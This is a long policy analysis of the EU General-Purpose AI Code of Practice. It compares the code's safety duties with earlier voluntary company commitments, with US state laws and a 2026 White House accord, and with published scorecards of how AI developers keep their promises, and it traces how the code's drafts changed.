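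Under the code, companies also no longer have the final say on what the wording means. "As appropriate" appears four times in the eight Seoul paragraphs, and each time the company itself judged what was appropriate. The code uses "appropriate" even more often, but the AI Office can issue guidance on it, and the Court of Justice can overrule a company's reading of the Act. A company can easily satisfy a vague promise, but a vague legal duty may push it to do more than it thinks necessary, because it can't be sure what the regulator will consider enough.

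Companies also have less freedom to change their minds under the EU rules. Seoul signatories could let their approaches "evolve" as long as they explained the changes publicly. A company can leave the code, but Article 55 still applies to it. To escape the duties, it would have to stop offering systemic-risk models in the EU or persuade the Commission that its models do not belong in that category.

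This effect is weaker where a duty appears in the code but not in the Act. Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay", and only the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days. A company that has not signed the code could defend reporting somewhat later, though it would have to convince the Commission. It might also argue that it owed no report at all because, as Herbosch points out, the Act's definition of a serious incident suits finished AI systems better than models.

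### California and New York

American law has moved closer to the code since July 2025. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and report critical safety incidents. The law also extends protection for whistleblowers. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

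Californian law now includes counterparts to two duties that were new when the code came out, reporting incidents and protecting staff. It also makes two older voluntary promises mandatory, to write a safety framework and to publish it. California is stricter than the EU on publication, because its law requires developers to make their frameworks public, while the code usually requires them only to give their frameworks to the AI Office.

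The Californian law covers fewer companies than the EU's rules. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). That is ten times the EU's threshold. The Californian law's stricter duties apply only to developers with large revenues. Judging by Epoch AI's estimates, Mistral was well below the Californian threshold in mid-2025 but above the European one.

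California also has weaker means of checking compliance than the EU. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was campaigning against using the law as a national model, so it had reason to stress the weaknesses. But the EU's AI Office does receive each signatory's full framework and Model Report, whether or not it suspects a violation.

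New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the version it first passed required developers of frontier models to have safety and security protocols for assessing and reducing "critical harm" and to publish them in redacted form. This again resembles the safety framework that companies promised in Seoul.

The resemblance is probably not a coincidence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules, found that the most ambitious state proposals had failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. Caroli and Uuk describe the EU rules as reflecting what many companies already do, but that description may fit these state laws better than it fits the code.

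### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, for which the accord gave no dates.

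The companies agreed on dates in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By then, the White House's list of participants named SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, instead of xAI.

| Promise in the accord | Date | Closest duty in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Testing, monitoring and safeguards (Commitments 3 and 5) |
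| An internal team to check that the controls work | 31 December 2026 | Monitoring and assurance (Measure 8.1) |
| An external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 | External assurance "as appropriate" (Measure 8.1) |
| An independent board committee to oversee the work | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Oversight by the board or another independent body (Measure 8.1) |

Three of the four layers concern governance, on which Seoul signatories had promised only to assign roles, responsibilities and resources. The accord arguably goes further than the code on outside auditors, because its auditor checks whether a company's controls work, while the code requires outside assurance of risk management only where appropriate. The code's external evaluators mainly test the model itself. A company that hires an auditor to comply with the accord has therefore not necessarily met the EU's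 requirement for independent model tests, or vice versa.

The accord is a much weaker obligation. It creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, as Mascellino reported. Stan noted that the audits have no completion deadline. The companies promised only that they would "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committees by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

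The administration has made other requests outside the accord. In October its AI task force told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Several leading developers had also agreed in May to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, access to frontier models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. The code requires less, because the AI Office might not receive the Model Report until launch day and the code gives it no right to try the model first.

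None of these American measures was in place when Caroli and Uuk wrote, so they are not evidence that the code repeated existing promises. But they reduce the extra work the code now creates for the largest American developers, which have to write frameworks and report incidents in California anyway and have promised Washington an outside auditor. The measures have no equivalent for some of the code's duties, such as testing for harmful manipulation and giving outside researchers free access to less-guarded versions of a model.

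The accord also covers Meta and Nvidia, which have not signed the code. They promised the White House an external auditor and an independent board committee, so they may end up with much of the governance structure that Measure 8.1 describes. They could cite that structure to the Commission as part of their evidence that they comply with Article 55 by other means, but would still need to show that they test their models, reduce the risks, report incidents and secure the weights.

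## Did companies already do what they had promised?

A duty that repeats a promise adds little work for a company that has kept the promise, and a lot for one that hasn't. Several groups of researchers have scored how fully AI companies kept the promises they made in Washington and Seoul. Nearly all their evidence comes from documents the companies published.

### The White House promises at the end of 2024

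*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. The promise to protect model weights, for instance, became three indicators.

A company earned a point only for evidence it had itself published by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 76% of the 480 cases. The whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, it is hard to say what counts as "protecting children".

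The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The table shows the share of indicators that companies met for each promise. The last column adds up the Forum members' individual results.

| Promise | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
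|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 81% |
| Research societal risks | 55% | 75% |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 83% |
| Red-team models | 35% | 67% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% | 75% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | 44% |

The study gives two average scores for model weights. The abstract reports 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero. Either way, companies scored lower on average on this promise than on any other.

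The Forum members' lead partly supports the defenders of the EU rules, because these companies are among the most likely to be covered. But a good part of their overall scores came from promises, such as labelling, that the safety chapter does not require. The promises on red-teaming and protecting weights are closer to the code's duties, and the six companies met only 20 of 36 indicators on those two. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk on the White House list. They were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

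Some other developers of very large models did much worse. The six White House signatories on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list averaged 66%, but Nvidia scored 50% and Inflection AI 37%.

The study's main limitation is that companies score zero where they disclose nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and they have good reason not to describe how they protect their model weights. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise. Because the scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, they probably favour large companies with staff to write reports.

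Scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other behaviour worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Every company earned a point for belonging to a government-run consortium, whether or not it shared anything there.

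A Stanford fellowship funded one of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, who also had a role in the EU's code of practice. The paper states that the two projects were unrelated.

### Who published a safety framework

Outsiders can most easily check the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave Anthropic the best grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F.

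Of the eventual 20 signatories, 12 had published a framework by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken their promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, named six of the eight: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Judging by the list of signatories, the other two are IBM and Samsung.

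Of the nine Seoul signatories on Epoch AI's list, only Inflection AI, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had not published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Mistral's case shows how hard it is to judge conduct from the outside. It signed the code, so it may have a framework that only the AI Office has seen. It has still broken its Seoul promise to publish one.

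### How good the frameworks are

SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere was last at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, which gives a rough measure of the "cherry picking" that Campos described.

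Some of the biggest gaps were in areas the code covers. The code requires measurable risk tiers, but all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. It also requires a search for systemic risks beyond the four it names, and none of the companies described a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Most of the frameworks also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

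These percentages do not measure compliance with the code. SaferAI deliberately set an ambitious standard, and its criteria only partly resemble the code's provisions. It also checked only whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was well designed or whether the company kept it. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

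SaferAI is not a neutral judge either. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Two of the study's six authors, Campos and Papadatos, had also both argued in 2025 that the code would change companies' practices, so the study's scores don't independently confirm that view.

### A wider assessment of conduct

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades into a score between 0 and 4.3. Anthropic led with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The other five scored below 1, with Mistral last at 0.33.

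Several of the findings bear directly on the code's duties:

- **External evaluators:** almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use within the company.
- **Intended behaviour:** only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a detailed account of how their models should behave. The code requires one in every Model Report.
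- **Incident reports:** OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, although it had signed the code. It nevertheless told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach in July.
- **Protection for staff:** only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed parts of theirs.

The index also depends on what companies choose to reveal. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire, and all four were among the five lowest scorers. The institute does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough about it. Reviewers were free to decide how much each indicator counted, so another panel might have produced different grades.

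The institute campaigns for strict rules on AI, and it took part in drafting the code. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several prominent panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. This probably makes the grades harsher overall, but it doesn't obviously explain how the companies rank against each other.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed companies' practices below emerging standards, including the code. Its reviewers found that companies lacked basics such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds. These findings are in tension with the article that Uuk, the institute's head of EU policy, had published with Caroli five months earlier. The article relied mainly on the existence of published frameworks, whereas the reviewers looked at what the frameworks contained and what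 companies did.

### Signs of retreat before the code

On 25 June 2025, two weeks before the code came out, more than 40 academics and civil society groups wrote to European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu. CAIDP supported the letter, and its page *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* quotes the warning that major developers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing around model releases".

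The signatories also argued that most of the obligations would reach between five and 15 companies and overlap with existing practice, according to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*. Both this overlap and the retreat they described could be real if companies had adopted good practices and were now abandoning them. The code would then be useful mainly for stopping companies from dropping those practices. But the signatories were lobbying for mandatory outside testing and a larger AI Office, so they had reason to stress both the retreat and the modest burden.

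Some reporting supports the warning about testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, relaying a Financial Times investigation, says testers at OpenAI got days to examine new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The code gives 20 business days as an example, so OpenAI would have had to justify such short tests or lengthen them.

Google faced a similar complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a model card a month later, but the campaign group PauseAI (2025) accused it in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises because the card contained nothing substantial about outside testing. According to TIME, Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested the model. The dispute is hard to settle because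 the Seoul text leaves the use of outside testers largely to the company and, unlike the code, sets no deadline for reporting on it.

Falling scores are weaker evidence of a retreat than changes to the companies' frameworks. In July 2025, TIME reported that SaferAI had rated Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower than in October 2024, but SaferAI had changed its method in between and no longer counted research papers and model cards. xAI, by contrast, changed its framework itself. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

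### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment. Version 3.0 separates the measures the company will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Much of what Anthropic had promised to do alone, including protecting model weights against theft by states, is now only a recommendation.

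Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

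Competition was behind all of this. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, but it also shows the limits of voluntary promises, because the company that made the best-known commitment to pause concluded that it could not be the only one bound.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called the change the policy's most significant update yet but thought it less dramatic than it first appeared. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and a footnote in the old policy had already allowed it to lower them if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund welcomed the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months, and preferred an honest policy to a promise that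 the company would not keep. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would use it as an excuse.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Anthropic revised its policy three more times between April and May, but the institute was still urging it to restore its commitment to pause.

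These changes weaken the argument that the code repeats what companies have already accepted. The duty to halt was one of the few in the code worded similarly to a Seoul promise. The Seoul text has not changed, but four leading signatories now have looser policies of their own. The code's duty still applies to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have signed the code. They could try to include competitors' behaviour in their criteria for acceptable risk, but they would have to justify that to the AI Office.

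Anthropic's new policy also omits some risks that the code requires developers to assess. It no longer includes radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations. The company handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers incident reporting under Californian and EU law. Ratings based only on the voluntary policy are therefore a poor measure of how well Anthropic complies with the code.

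Other frameworks have moved closer to the code. By the end of 2025 Google DeepMind's framework addressed all four risks named in the code, and Meta has since added the provisions on loss of control that Papadatos had found missing. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies had published fuller frameworks as deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. Some of what companies do in 2026 probably results from the new laws, so it isn't evidence that the laws only required what companies were already doing.

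### Where the code would change least and most

The table shows the three sets of scores for the developers most likely to be covered. ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco are also on Epoch AI's list but do not appear in any of the three sets.

| Developer | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Framework score, 2025 | Safety Index score out of 4.3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
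| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Inflection AI | 37% | None published | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Did not sign | None published | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | None published | 0.87 |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | None published | 0.33 |

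Each study used its own standard, so the percentages in different columns are not comparable. The order of the companies is more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two in all three studies, although the researchers asked different questions and looked at different years. However, all three methods give higher scores to companies that publish a lot, so they may share a bias.

Studies of this kind are most reliable when a company promised to publish something. They can show that Mistral did not publish a framework, but not whether Meta protects its weights well or whether an executive at Amazon can stop a launch in practice. Academics would need internal documents to check either of these, and they lack the AI Office's power to demand them.

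The code probably changes least for Anthropic and OpenAI. Both already test for most of the dangers it names and publish much of what a Model Report must contain. They would still need measurable risk tiers and more independent evaluators, and OpenAI would need a firm procedure for reporting incidents. Google has more to do on governance, since the institute's reviewers could not tell which body at the company could stop a release over executives' objections. Microsoft and Amazon had kept most of their White House promises by the end of 2024, but their frameworks scored no better than the median.

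xAI would have to change much more. It signed the safety chapter, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking its risk thresholds to decisions about release. Zhipu AI and Alibaba start from a similar position if they offer their largest models in the EU.

Judging by the public evidence, Mistral, a European company, will have to build the most from scratch unless it persuades the Commission that its models are not among the most advanced.

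## What companies objected to, what the drafters changed, and what compliance costs

Mistral, which seems to have the most to build, also asked the EU for more time. In early July 2025, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was among the 46 heads of European companies who called for a two-year pause. Such complaints are evidence of heavy safety duties only if they come from companies that have those duties and are about the safety chapter rather than another part of the rules. Most of the public complaints fail at least one of these conditions.

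### Who asked for a pause

*Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) names ASML, Philips and Siemens among the signatories, alongside Mistral. ASML makes chipmaking machines, Philips medical equipment, and Siemens industrial technology. None of the three is on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of developers with models above 10^25 operations. Mistral is the only European company on that list, so it was probably the only signatory with systemic-risk duties.

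The company heads argued that a pause would allow "reasonable implementation by companies" and further simplification of the rules. They wanted the pause to cover high-risk AI systems as well as general-purpose models. For a maker of medical devices, the high-risk rules matter far more than the safety chapter.

Thirty-three start-up founders and investors called the code "incomplete", which was fair because the Commission had missed its 2 May deadline and had not yet published the text. But few start-ups can pay for a training run that costs tens of millions of euros. Start-ups that build on another company's model have an interest in what that company must tell them, which the transparency chapter covers.

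Even Mistral's signature on the call for more time is weak evidence against the safety duties, because a company can want more time and still think the duties manageable. Nemitz and Oueslati cite an interview from earlier in 2025 in which Mensch said that Europe's main problem was not regulation but fragmented markets and slow adoption of AI. Within days of the code's publication, Mistral announced that it would sign the code, as the MLex journalist Luca Bertuzzi noted in an interview with Jahangir (2025), *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*.

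The Commission replied to the letter that companies already had time. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that officials were considering implementing the code at the end of 2025, well before enforcement began in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

### What Meta, Google and xAI said

Statements from the large American developers are better evidence, because the duties apply to those companies. Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

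The second complaint has some substance. Article 55 does not mention safety frameworks, chief risk officers or a two-day deadline for reporting incidents. Laura Caroli, who later defended the rules with Uuk, had criticised an earlier draft on similar grounds in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*. She thought one measure, on how companies that build on a model should test it, went beyond the letter and intentions of the Act. She also wanted the drafters to make clear that companies could not be fined for missing internal deadlines that the Act doesn't contain.

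The usual reply is that the code is voluntary, so Meta can comply with Article 55 in its own way. Nemitz and Oueslati add that Meta announced its refusal in February 2025, months before the text was final, which they took as a sign that the decision had little to do with the code's content. That inference goes slightly too far, since Meta had two drafts to judge by, the second of them detailed. But the timing does make the refusal weak evidence of how heavy the final duties are.

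Google signed with reservations. It said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than early drafts had, but it was still worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

The copyright complaint does not concern the safety chapter. The worry about approvals seems overstated, because the AI Office does not approve models before release, although proper testing may take weeks. The worry about trade secrets is partly justified. External evaluators must agree to keep commercial information confidential, but the AI Office receives the framework and Model Report unredacted, and the company has to trust the office to keep them secure.

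xAI took the opposite course from a company that finds safety rules intolerable. It signed the safety chapter and rejected the other two, saying that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. xAI had one of the weaker safety records among the large developers, so its signature is no proof that it found the chapter easy. It does suggest that copyright was the greater obstacle.

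### Four drafts in eight months

The drafters published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and revised it twice before the final version of July 2025. They received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. They explained many of their changes in notes beside the text and often named the group that had asked for a change, so readers can follow a demand from one draft to the next.

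The table compares *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) with *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) and the final text. It leaves out the first draft, which was mostly an outline with open questions.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
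|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four, without discrimination | The same four, plus a search for others |
| External testing before release | In two situations only | For every identified risk, with exceptions, from November 2025 | For every identified risk, with exceptions |
| First report of a serious incident | Without undue delay | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 2 to 15 days |
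| Keeping incident records | 12 months | 36 months | Five years |
| Regular review of the framework | Every six months | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |
| Publishing frameworks and Model Reports | Required, with redactions | Only where necessary | Summaries only, where necessary |
| Lighter rules for smaller firms | Small and medium-sized companies | Small and medium-sized companies | Also slightly larger companies |

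The number of commitments for covered developers fell from 19 to 16 and then to 10. The code's requirements shrank much less than these numbers suggest, because the drafters often merged commitments instead of deleting them. For example, the second draft had separate commitments for safety frameworks and for reviews of those frameworks, but the final text puts both under Commitment 1.

### The list of compulsory risks

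Removing discrimination from the compulsory list caused more protest than any other change. The second draft had required companies to assess whether a model's tendencies could cause illegal discrimination on a large scale, for instance if many employers or banks used the model to make automated decisions. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration", along with threats to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes.

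The drafters wrote that some of the risks they left out were serious, but that other laws dealt with them better. They named the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's privacy law), the Digital Services Act (on online platforms), the Digital Markets Act (on dominant technology companies) and the AI Act's own rules for AI systems. They also relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. On this reading, discrimination is not a systemic risk, because weak models can also produce discriminatory results.

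Eight of the AI Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei for the Parliament and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the member states under the Spanish presidency. They complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become voluntary, which they had never intended. They argued that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks developers must assess. In their view, a model's capabilities help decide whether the rules cover it, but the developer of a covered model must assess every systemic risk it poses, whether or not that risk comes from those capabilities.

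*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a paper by the digital rights organisation CDT, disputed the drafters' other argument law by law. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and contains no duty to assess risks to rights. The rules for high-risk systems apply to the builder of the finished product, who usually can't change the underlying model.

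CDT also disputed the claim that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger language models were better at processing African-American English than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This is good evidence that some risks to rights grow with capability, though it doesn't show that all of them do.

The Act's definition of systemic risk lists negative effects on fundamental rights among the things that make a risk systemic, which supports the lawmakers' reading. But it also says that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, a requirement that has little effect under that reading.

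The final text is a compromise. The compulsory list still has four risks, but every signatory must also search for others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to consider relevant information from the AI Office in this search, so the office can draw attention to a neglected risk.

The lawmakers won a requirement that developers search for further systemic risks, but a developer can still conclude that its model poses none. They also won some wording on manipulation. Its definition in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

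Removing discrimination from the code brought it closer to the companies' own frameworks, which concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models. But it also left the code weaker on discrimination than the White House promises of 2023, which had covered it.

### External evaluation

The drafters weakened the requirement for outside testing, then strengthened it again. According to Caroli in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the first draft provided for testing by independent experts before and after a model's release, but left open who would qualify.

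Developers objected that outside testing might be unnecessary and onerous, that there were too few evaluators capable of doing it, and that it could become a system of approval before release. Other participants wanted outside testing to be mandatory, and Caroli noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed with them.

The second draft gave the developers much of what they wanted. A company could do without outside assessors if it could show that its model was no riskier than those already on the EU market and its own staff had the necessary expertise and information. The drafters added that companies were free to disagree with an assessor's recommendations. CSIS called this probably the draft's most notable concession to industry.

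Three months later, the drafters reversed it. The third draft required outside assessment of every systemic risk a company had identified, unless the model was similar to or derived from a safe one. To address the complaint about a shortage of evaluators, the drafters gave companies until November 2025 to find an evaluator. They also allowed companies to reject evaluators who would not protect trade secrets, and explained that the AI Office did not have to be the evaluator.

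The final text has no such grace period, though the AI Office's lenient first year had a similar effect. It is also narrower, requiring outside evaluators only to test the model, whereas the third draft called for them to assess the risk as a whole, including by testing the model. An evaluator might therefore measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack without judging whether the company's estimate of the resulting harm is sensible.

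Developers got only some of what they wanted. The drafters narrowed the evaluators' task and let developers skip outside testing if they can't find a suitable evaluator, but made such testing the default despite developers' objections.

### Reporting and publication

The code's rules on serious incidents became stricter with each draft. Under the second draft, companies had to report without undue delay, as the Act requires, and concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify. Participants from all sides supported incident reporting but wanted clearer deadlines. The drafters responded by adapting the Act's rules for high-risk systems to set the limits of 2 to 15 days. The period for keeping records grew fivefold between December and July.

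The drafters gave companies more of what they wanted on internal paperwork. The first draft included a yearly review of the safety framework. The second made the review six-monthly and added a separate check on whether the company was following its framework. Many participants, especially developers, said this would create too much paperwork for too little gain in safety. The drafters returned to a yearly review and dropped the separate check, but the final text restores the check as part of the yearly review.

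The third draft also introduced an early assessment of each new model, which a company would have had to send to the AI Office within four weeks of notifying it about the model. The regulator would have learned about the model's expected capabilities and risks well before launch. The final text requires the company to have its framework ready by that deadline, but allows it to submit the Model Report as late as launch day.

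Unlike the incident-reporting requirements, the publication requirements became weaker over successive drafts. The second draft required companies to publish their frameworks and Model Reports with redactions. The third required publication only where it was necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, a change that CDT said made secrecy the default. The final version limited required publication to summaries.

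The drafters wrote in the third draft that publishing such documents "already is a common practice in the industry", and that they had changed the requirement to fit the AI Act better. So they knowingly asked for less on this point than many companies were already doing. In her interview with Bertuzzi, Jahangir mentioned that members of the European Parliament had complained that the Commission allowed further cuts to public transparency at the last minute.

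### Relief for smaller firms

The drafters promised simpler rules for small companies in all four versions and gradually worked out the details. In the second draft, a large company would have a chief risk officer and an internal audit function, while a small one could make a single executive responsible for risk. The final text extends such relief to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized.

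The drafters also removed a provision that would have helped companies of every size. The third draft presumed that a company had met the requirements on resources and risk culture if it followed certain international standards or the risk management framework of NIST, an American standards agency. The preamble to the final version says only that signatories may be able to rely on international standards, so a company that already follows them has less certainty that it complies.

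The relief is probably worth less than it sounds, because a company much smaller than OpenAI can still be far too large to qualify. The third draft defined a small or medium-sized company as one with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover under €50 million or a balance sheet under €43 million. Staff and revenue in the rest of the corporate group may also count toward these limits.

### The charge of privileged access

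Ten days before the code came out, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of the AI governance non-profit The Future Society accused the Commission of favouring a few leading US companies. They wrote that these companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and had exclusive access to the latest text, while about a thousand other participants had neither.

They thought the companies could exert such pressure because the Commission wanted their signatures. American companies could threaten not to sign, and a refusal would embarrass the Commission and please a US government that opposed European digital rules. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission not to give in, arguing that companies often declare new rules impossible and then comply, as Google did when it had to remove search results under the EU's right to erasure.

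Bertuzzi partly replied to this in his interview with Jahangir. He said that under the Act, officials develop a code of practice with the companies it concerns, and others only contribute. Developers were also the least happy with the result. Of the many people he had spoken to, he said "No one is happy", though he described civil society as mildly happy.

The plan gave developers some special access from the start. In November 2024, CSIS described a separate series of workshops for them, although they made up only 4% of participants at the opening meeting. Caroli predicted that the frankest discussions would happen there, and later warned that a code written against the industry would have no legitimacy. This is a reasonable defence of the workshops, since only developers could say whether a test was feasible.

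It is a poor defence of showing the text to only some participants. Bertuzzi's own reporting supports the critics. He said the Commission first offered a grace period in private meetings with developers and admitted it only after press reports. The charge of unequal access therefore looks largely justified, but that doesn't mean the companies got the code they wanted.

### Was the code cut down to existing practice?

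The drafters eased some duties and tightened others. Companies' objections helped to reduce internal paperwork. The drafters also removed from the compulsory list a risk that few frameworks covered, and cut the duty to publish to less than common practice. But they made external testing the norm, set deadlines for incident reports, and kept harmful manipulation on the list although the Frontier Model Forum had left it off its own. So they did not consistently remove whatever companies were not already doing, which would have made the defenders' claim true almost by design.

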